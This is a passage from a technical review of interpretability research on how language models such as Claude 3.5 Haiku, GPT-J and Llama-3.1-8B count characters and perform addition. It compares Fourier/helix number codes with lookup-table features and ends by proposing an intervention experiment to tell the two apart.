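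Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. A single threshold on a weighted sum is enough to determine which quantity is larger, whereas addition needs an extra nonlinear step to detect one particular sum. On real text, the boundary predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the error comes from uncertainty in Haiku's prediction of the next word.

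### What each description made easier

The researchers first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They had not separated the line width from the current position, and had not expected to find the width only at the line breaks. The researchers learned what to measure from an attribution graph, which showed features for previous line lengths, the current count and the distance to the limit.

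The geometric description makes the comparison between the two counts easier to understand. In it, each attention head performs one operation, shifting one curve along the other. The feature description represents the same operation as a large set of connections between count features and width features, and Gurnee and colleagues call this extra detail a "complexity tax".

After finding one head that shifts the curve, the researchers correctly predicted from the geometry that there had to be others, because a single head's output could not bend enough to separate all the values. The heads that initially count the characters work together in a similar way. Five heads in the first layer each contribute a nearly straight line, and these add up to a curve.

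Knowing how the heads work also helped the researchers find text that disrupts the model's line-break predictions. Some counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and pairs that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

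The geometric method worked because character count is a known quantity that researchers can vary and measure. Gurnee and colleagues used only features to study the parts of the task that concern meaning, such as choosing the next word. They also found no complete geometric account of the final decision, which has to handle words of more than one token.

This case helps explain how the two descriptions can fit together, but it is less useful for understanding how Haiku adds. The representation of the character count has no decimal periods, and attention compares the count with the line width, whereas MLP layers seem to do most of the addition in GPT-J and Llama.

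Studying features alone can also be misleading about counting. Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only after measuring their activity on text with controlled line widths. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found similar hill-shaped responses to position in open models, and reported that automatically generated labels often missed the features' role in counting.

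## Tests of whether both accounts describe one mechanism

The most complete account based on number codes describes GPT-J, and the most complete account based on steps describes Claude 3.5 Haiku. Comparing the two can suggest a shared mechanism but can't establish one, because *Convergent Evolution* found that models with similar number codes can still differ in functional structure. Evidence for the three conditions of a joint account therefore has to come from a single model. The steps must be functions of the code, interventions must produce the effects that both accounts predict, and at least one account must explain each large effect.

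Studies of Llama-3.1-8B come closest to providing this evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the model's number helices, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* found 28 neurons that do much of the adding in layer 18. Nikankin and colleagues labelled rule-like neurons in a near relative, Llama3-8B.

### Neurons that follow waves and rules

The first condition is partly met in these 28 neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found them with distributed alignment search, a method that learns a small set of directions in the residual stream. Swapping the values along these directions between two prompts should change the answer as an assumed algorithm predicts. The researchers then kept the neurons in layer 18 that write mostly into the directions for the result. They were not searching for waves, and found the regular periods in the neurons' activity only afterwards.

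Some of these neurons also look like entries in a lookup table. One period-5 neuron helps answer questions such as "It is currently 15:00. What time will it be in six hours?" One of its two weighted sums is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number of hours added leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron multiplies the two sums, so it responds roughly to "remainder 0 plus remainder 1".

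On questions about months, one of the two neurons with period 2 fires for even+odd and the other fires only for even+even. The second can't be a simple detector of even sums, because it doesn't fire for odd+odd. It responds to one combination of inputs, as a lookup-table feature does, and writes to a Fourier feature.

These neurons' periods are too short for them to be entries in a table of last digits, but they could belong to smaller tables, one with four entries for remainders after division by 2 and another with 25 entries for remainders after division by 5. A model that adds by combining the results of several small tables would fit both accounts. But the evidence for such tables comes from problems about hours and months, and nobody has yet used the number codes to derive the more mixed patterns that these neurons show in plain sums.

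### Transcoder features and the neurons beneath them

Haiku's lookup-table features belong to a transcoder, so a joint account also has to connect transcoder features with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined this connection in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In late layers, these neuron features make up roughly half of all feature activity.

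One case study compares the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with transcoder features. The features had the same periods as the neurons, and removing either the features or the neurons had similar effects. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of unit on addition in one model, although it does not reconstruct the path from "6 plus 9" to 95 that the Haiku study traced.

Their results also show how a transcoder can make a neuron look more selective than it is. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature typically fired only about a third as often as its neuron. Raising a neuron's threshold can have a similar effect. For example, a broadly tuned neuron that adds one cosine for each last digit fires on 41 of the 100 digit pairs when its threshold is 0, but on only 13, about a third as many, when its threshold is 1.2. Those 13 are still a group of neighbouring pairs rather than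 a single entry such as 6 and 9.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders from different random starting weights. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and about 7,600 of these were neuron features. The same comparison could help with the "6 plus 9" feature, since a feature that recurs in every run is less likely to be an accident of training. But recurrence wouldn't prove that it is a neuron feature. In a transcoder with a million features, fewer than half of the recurring ones were neuron features, and Haiku's transcoder has 30 million.

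### Features without a simple wave description

The features for numbers beginning with 9 or 95 are harder to write as functions of the helix, and Ameisen and colleagues consider them impossible to describe in Fourier terms. For sums from 0 to 198, the helix's linear component can separate the nineties from other numbers. One unit fires when the sum is above 89.5, another fires when it is above 99.5, and a later unit subtracts the second from the first. The larger difficulty is that the feature for numbers beginning with 9 also promotes 9 itself and the numbers from 900 to 999.

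Those groups do recur at a fixed interval on a logarithmic scale, because each is ten times the previous one. A circle for a number's logarithm would therefore place them together. Neither the helix nor Levy and Geva's digit circles include one, so a joint account would have to add it or explain first digits in another way.

The feature for "simple" numbers may be a smaller problem, because it could just reflect which numbers are common in text and play no part in adding. Removing it during ordinary sums would test this. If it plays no part in adding, the model should lose some of its bias towards round numbers but still get the last digit of 36+59 right.

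Ameisen and colleagues warn that some roughly periodic features may be artefacts of the number code, so a joint account need not give every feature a role in the calculation. But researchers can't dismiss a feature as an artefact merely because it doesn't fit the account. They need an independent test, such as whether the feature recurs across training runs or whether removing it changes the answer.

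### Changing one part and predicting the other

The most informative result on the second condition in Llama comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which set the two parity neurons to zero at the last token of questions about months. This moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

A representation-based explanation predicts this. Suppose each possible answer gets a score for how well it matches the sum on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The right answer scores 2.88 higher than its immediate neighbours. Without period 2, that gap shrinks to 0.88, while the gap to answers two steps away stays at 2.5. Removing period 2 should therefore mainly favour the immediate neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

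The researchers also changed the model's representation of the sum directly. They trained probes to find Fourier features in plain addition, then used the probes to alter the sum in tasks about months, weekdays and hours. In "What is four months after March?", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. The probes had not been trained on any of these tasks, but steering with them changed the answers on all three.

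Patching between tasks supports the same conclusion. When researchers copied the model's internal result for 6+8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the fourteenth month counting from January. Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time. For months, they worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly. Copying from "twenty months after October" into a plain sum often produced 30, the sum of 10 and 20, even though the model had answered the original question wrongly. Among the month questions the model got wrong, patching produced the correct sum 63 per cent of the time.

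These experiments connect the code of the sum with the answer, and the parity experiment connects two neurons with the code. None of them tests whether changing the angle of one input turns the right neurons on and off. The researchers also changed several periods at once, so the experiments don't isolate the last digit.

Haiku lacks evidence linking its addition table to a number code in the same model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the "9 plus 9" feature as Haiku completed a citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. If Haiku represents the sum on a circle with period 10, the replacement should also have turned the sum's angle from 180 to 288 degrees. Measuring that angle would test for the link.

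### Separate circuits for each digit

A third description divides the calculation by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that language models compute the units, tens and hundreds with separate groups of MLP neurons. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all store a three-digit number as one token, and Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time.

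To find the groups, they measured how well each neuron's activity distinguishes the additions in one column. A neuron that responds similarly to 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 may help compute the units digit, since all three have 7+1 in the units column. They then patched one group at a time. For example, in the run on 347+231=578, they replaced the activity of the units neurons with those neurons' activity from the run on 261+512=773. If the groups are independent, the answer should become 573.

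The model gave exactly the intended mixed answer in these shares of additions:

| Model | Units patched | Tens patched | Hundreds patched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The successes show that neurons can control one digit without controlling the others. The figures are somewhat optimistic, however, because Baeumel and colleagues report results at the selection threshold that worked best for each group. The groups are also very large. In Llama 3 8B, on average about 60 per cent of a layer's neurons belonged to at least one group, whereas *Arithmetic in the Wild* identified 0.2 per cent of the neurons in layer 18. Patching such large groups may well affect several mechanisms at once.

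In a small follow-up, Baeumel and colleagues found rule-like neurons in the groups for the matching digits. A neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits. This would make some neurons that seem awkward to describe with waves simple to describe with digits, since "900 to 999" means that the hundreds digit is 9.

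The researchers' experiment with carries is a harder test for both main accounts. The first set of problems contained no carries, so they also patched the units neurons from 347+415=762, where 7+5 produces a carry, into the run on 347+231=578. If the patch changes only the units digit, the answer should be 572, but if it also transfers the carry, the answer should be 582. Across 200 such pairs, answers without the carry, like 572, gained the most probability.

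Suppose the model selects the number ending in 2 that is closest to an unchanged size estimate of 578. It should output 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. The circle with period 100 also favours 582, because 82 is closer to 78 than 72 is. For this pair, the rough-size path in Haiku and the helix in GPT-J therefore lead to the same prediction, while a separate code for the tens digit leads to a different one.

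The published averages don't distinguish the rule of choosing the closest number from independent digits. If the digits are spread evenly, the closest-number rule predicts a changed tens digit in only about 42 per cent of such pairs. In most of the others, both predict the same answer. Separating the pairs by what the closest-number rule predicts would make the existing experiment much more informative.

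### Carries and parity in wrong answers

*The Shape of Addition* studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers, one digit of the answer at a time. It describes the carry into a column as a continuous quantity, called the carry potential:

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the tens digit of 36+59, the units column adds up to 15, so the potential is 1.5. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and 3+5+1 gives 9.

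The researchers propose that the model estimates this potential with some noise. Let $\delta$ be the part after the decimal point, $\sigma$ the typical size of the noise, and $Q(x)$ the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The chance of a wrong carry is then

$$Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\sigma=0.05$, the value that best fitted the model's errors, a potential of 1.9 gives an error about 2.3 per cent of the time, while 1.5 gives almost none. The measured errors clustered where the potential was close to a whole number, and the formula explained 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate.

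To test this causally, the researchers moved final-layer activations along a direction that separates two carry states. Activations close to a boundary needed a smaller push to change the predicted digit than activations far from a boundary. In one group, for example, a push of about 0.1 or 0.3 was enough to change the model's wrong answers, while stable correct answers needed about 0.5.

This resembles Haiku, where one path supplies an exact digit and another an approximate size. In Qwen, too, the approximate part seems to fail more often. When the researchers recomputed the digits from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential, 86.7 per cent were right. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0 per cent, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 per cent.

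This resemblance is between the quantities, though, not the steps that compute them. *The Shape of Addition* acknowledges that it has not located the circuit that computes these quantities. Its main evidence also comes from the last layer, where the output digit is almost determined.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 problems and found that the same error formula did not work for multiplication. On products of two-digit numbers, the best version of the formula fitted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates worse than a constant did.

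They found a different pattern in that model. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one in 92.7 per cent of cases, compared with about 44 per cent by chance. We would expect something like this if the model scores digits by their match on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Wrong digits an even distance from the right one would score 0.5, and those an odd distance away would score 0.12 or less.

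The pattern doesn't distinguish the two accounts, because neurons with a rule for even and odd digits could produce it just as well. It was much weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at about 69 per cent, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Bolton and colleagues looked only at the answers, so their explanation, which relies on number codes inside the model, remains a hypothesis.

### Shapes inherited from other quantities

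The third condition is that no large effect falls outside both accounts. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, provide some evidence from the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found the helix. At the last token of sums and products, they looked for quantities such as the two inputs, the answer, its digits and the carry. For each, they checked whether a probe can find the quantity, what shape it forms, whether that shape really belongs to that quantity, and whether removing the shape affects the answer.

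These tests were run separately for each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and way of preparing the data. In the 619 addition cases where shapes could be compared, a "ribbon" (a helix whose radius changes steadily with the number) fitted best in 475 and a torus in 140. This refines the helix account more than it contradicts it, because a plain helix is a special case of a ribbon. The comparison used helices with a single circle, so it doesn't show that a ribbon fits better than the four-circle helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark.

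To test whether a shape belongs to a quantity, Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and refitted the shapes. They call a shape "owned" if the evidence for it grows after the removal, and "inherited" otherwise. Only 108 of 555 shapes were owned. Across both tasks, 46 of 1,330 cases passed all four tests.

The inherited shapes are weaker evidence against circular codes than these figures suggest. The last digit of 36+59 depends only on the sum in the units column, 15. The average activation for answers ending in 5 is therefore a weighted average of the activations for column sums of 5 and 15. Any direction that separates the averages for different last digits must also lie in the space of directions that separate the column sums. Removing that space also removes any shape for the last digit, even if the model uses that shape. Owned and inherited shapes affected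 the answer about equally often, in 41 and 42 per cent of cases.

The interventions bear more directly on what the accounts leave out. Kumar and colleagues removed either all the directions that a probe had found for a quantity or only those that its fitted shape occupies. Averaged over quantities and layers, accuracy on addition fell by these amounts:

| Model | All probe directions removed | Shape directions removed | Share of the effect |
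|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J | 21.5 points | 15.0 points | 70% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 15.5 points | 6.7 points | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3 points | 2.0 points | 32% |

In Llama, the fitted shapes account for only about a third of the probes' effect. This agrees with Kantamneni and Tegmark's weaker result from patching Llama's last token with a helix for the sum. The rest could come from other circles, since each fitted shape has at most two periods, or from information that isn't circular. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, too, the 28 neurons could not fully replace the rest of their layer, particularly for two large numbers. The third condition is therefore unproven for Llama, and nobody can assess it for Haiku's helix until someone fits one.

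### Why passing the same tests is not enough

Two incompatible explanations can sometimes pass the same tests. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. Several different circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same internal states.

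To claim that a network follows an algorithm, a researcher has to specify which of the network's internal states correspond to which steps of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) prove that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In one experiment, they achieved perfect agreement between an algorithm and language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

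For example, suppose a researcher claims that a network carries digits, and simply assigns every activation vector to a state of column addition. The vector for 36+59 gets the state "tens column 8, carry 1, last digit 5". To test the claim, the researcher replaces this vector with one whose state differs only in having a carry of 0, such as the vector for 32+53. The network then answers 85, as column addition predicts. But any network that adds correctly would pass this test, whether or not it carries, because the researcher has replaced the whole activation with that of another problem.

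One reply is to restrict the mapping. A Fourier feature is a pair of fixed directions, so an experimenter who changes the last digit must move every problem's activation within the same small set of directions, which makes the lookup trick impossible. However, an experimenter using this restriction would also reject a correct explanation if the model stores the relevant quantity in a more complicated way.

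A second reply is to require that the explanation correctly predict the effects of interventions that were not used to fit it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* does this when it finds Fourier features in plain sums and uses them to change answers about months. A complicated mapping that had only memorised the sums would not be expected to work on months. It is also useful to try the same method on a randomly initialised network. If it succeeds there too, its success doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

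Neither reply guarantees a unique explanation. A lookup table and a set of broadly tuned neurons produce the same code for every pair of whole numbers, so we can't tell them apart by restricting how we read that code. We need an intervention for which the two would give different results.

### A test between whole numbers

Such an intervention could move the last digit of one input part of the way to the next digit. In a model that is adding 36 and 59, the experimenter would:

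1. fit circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 to the activations at the token of the first number
2. shift the code of 36 on these circles gradually towards the code of 37
3. leave its line and its circle with period 100 unchanged
4. record the answer, the angle of the sum on the circle with period 10, and the activity of the features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 9".

If the model rotates, meaning that it adds the angles by multiplying the codes, the sum turns steadily from 180 to 216 degrees. If it has the lookup table built from three circles, the result depends on the threshold of the entries. The detector for 6 gives

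$$f(t)=\cos(36^\circ t)+\cos(72^\circ t)+\cos(180^\circ t)$$

after a fraction $t$ of the move. At the half-way point,

$$f(0.5)=0.95+0.81+0=1.76$$

The detector for 7 has the same value, because the code is equally far from both digits. The detector for 9 in the second number stays at 3, so both entries reach a total of 4.76. With a threshold of 4, each fires with an activation of 0.76, or 38 per cent of its normal strength. With a threshold of 5, neither fires.

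| Fraction of the move | Rotation | Table with threshold 4 | Table with threshold 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| ¼ | 189° | 180° | 180° |
| ½ | 198° | 198° | no signal |
| ¾ | 207° | 216° | 216° |
| 1 | 216° | 216° | 216° |

At the half-way point, rotation and the table with the lower threshold both give an angle of 198 degrees, so the angle alone can't distinguish them. The table reaches this angle by summing two equally active entries, which point to 180 and 216 degrees. That sum is only 72 per cent as long as usual, while rotation keeps the full length. The angles at one quarter and three quarters separate the two methods more clearly.

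The model's answer is a less sensitive measure than the angle. Halfway through a rotation, 95 and 96 match the last-digit code equally well, so the answer would depend on the size code, which hasn't changed. The table with threshold 4 produces the same tie. With threshold 5, the last-digit signal disappears, and the model should give a less precise answer near its size estimate. Suppressing the "6 plus 9" features in Haiku had a similar effect.

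The experimenter has to measure the sum's angle in the model as well as the transcoder features, because the features have their own thresholds. If the "6 plus 9" feature switches off abruptly and the "7 plus 9" feature switches on, but the sum's angle turns steadily, then the table is a property of the transcoder and the model itself calculates more smoothly. If the angle instead stays at 180 degrees and then jumps, the model's neurons probably work like a table. A steady turn would not prove that the model multiplies the codes, since broadly tuned neurons also give about 189 degrees after a quarter of the move.

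Llama-3.1-8B would be a practical choice because researchers have already fitted its number codes, identified its addition neurons and released transcoders for it. Plain sums could be hard to test if Llama mixes the two numbers before layer 18, so the experimenter could also use questions about hours. *Arithmetic in the Wild* changed each input separately in such questions with over 95 per cent accuracy. The full move from 36 to 37 should come first, as a control. If it doesn't produce 96, the intermediate results mean little. Codes between whole numbers never occur in normal use, so an odd response to them could reflect the unfamiliar input instead of the method of addition.

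Earlier studies have done parts of this experiment. Levy and Geva rotated digit circles by whole steps, *Arithmetic in the Wild* set the sum's circles to whole numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues switched off lookup-table features. None of these studies reports moving an input's last-digit code part of the way from one digit to another while recording both the angle of the sum and the lookup-table features.
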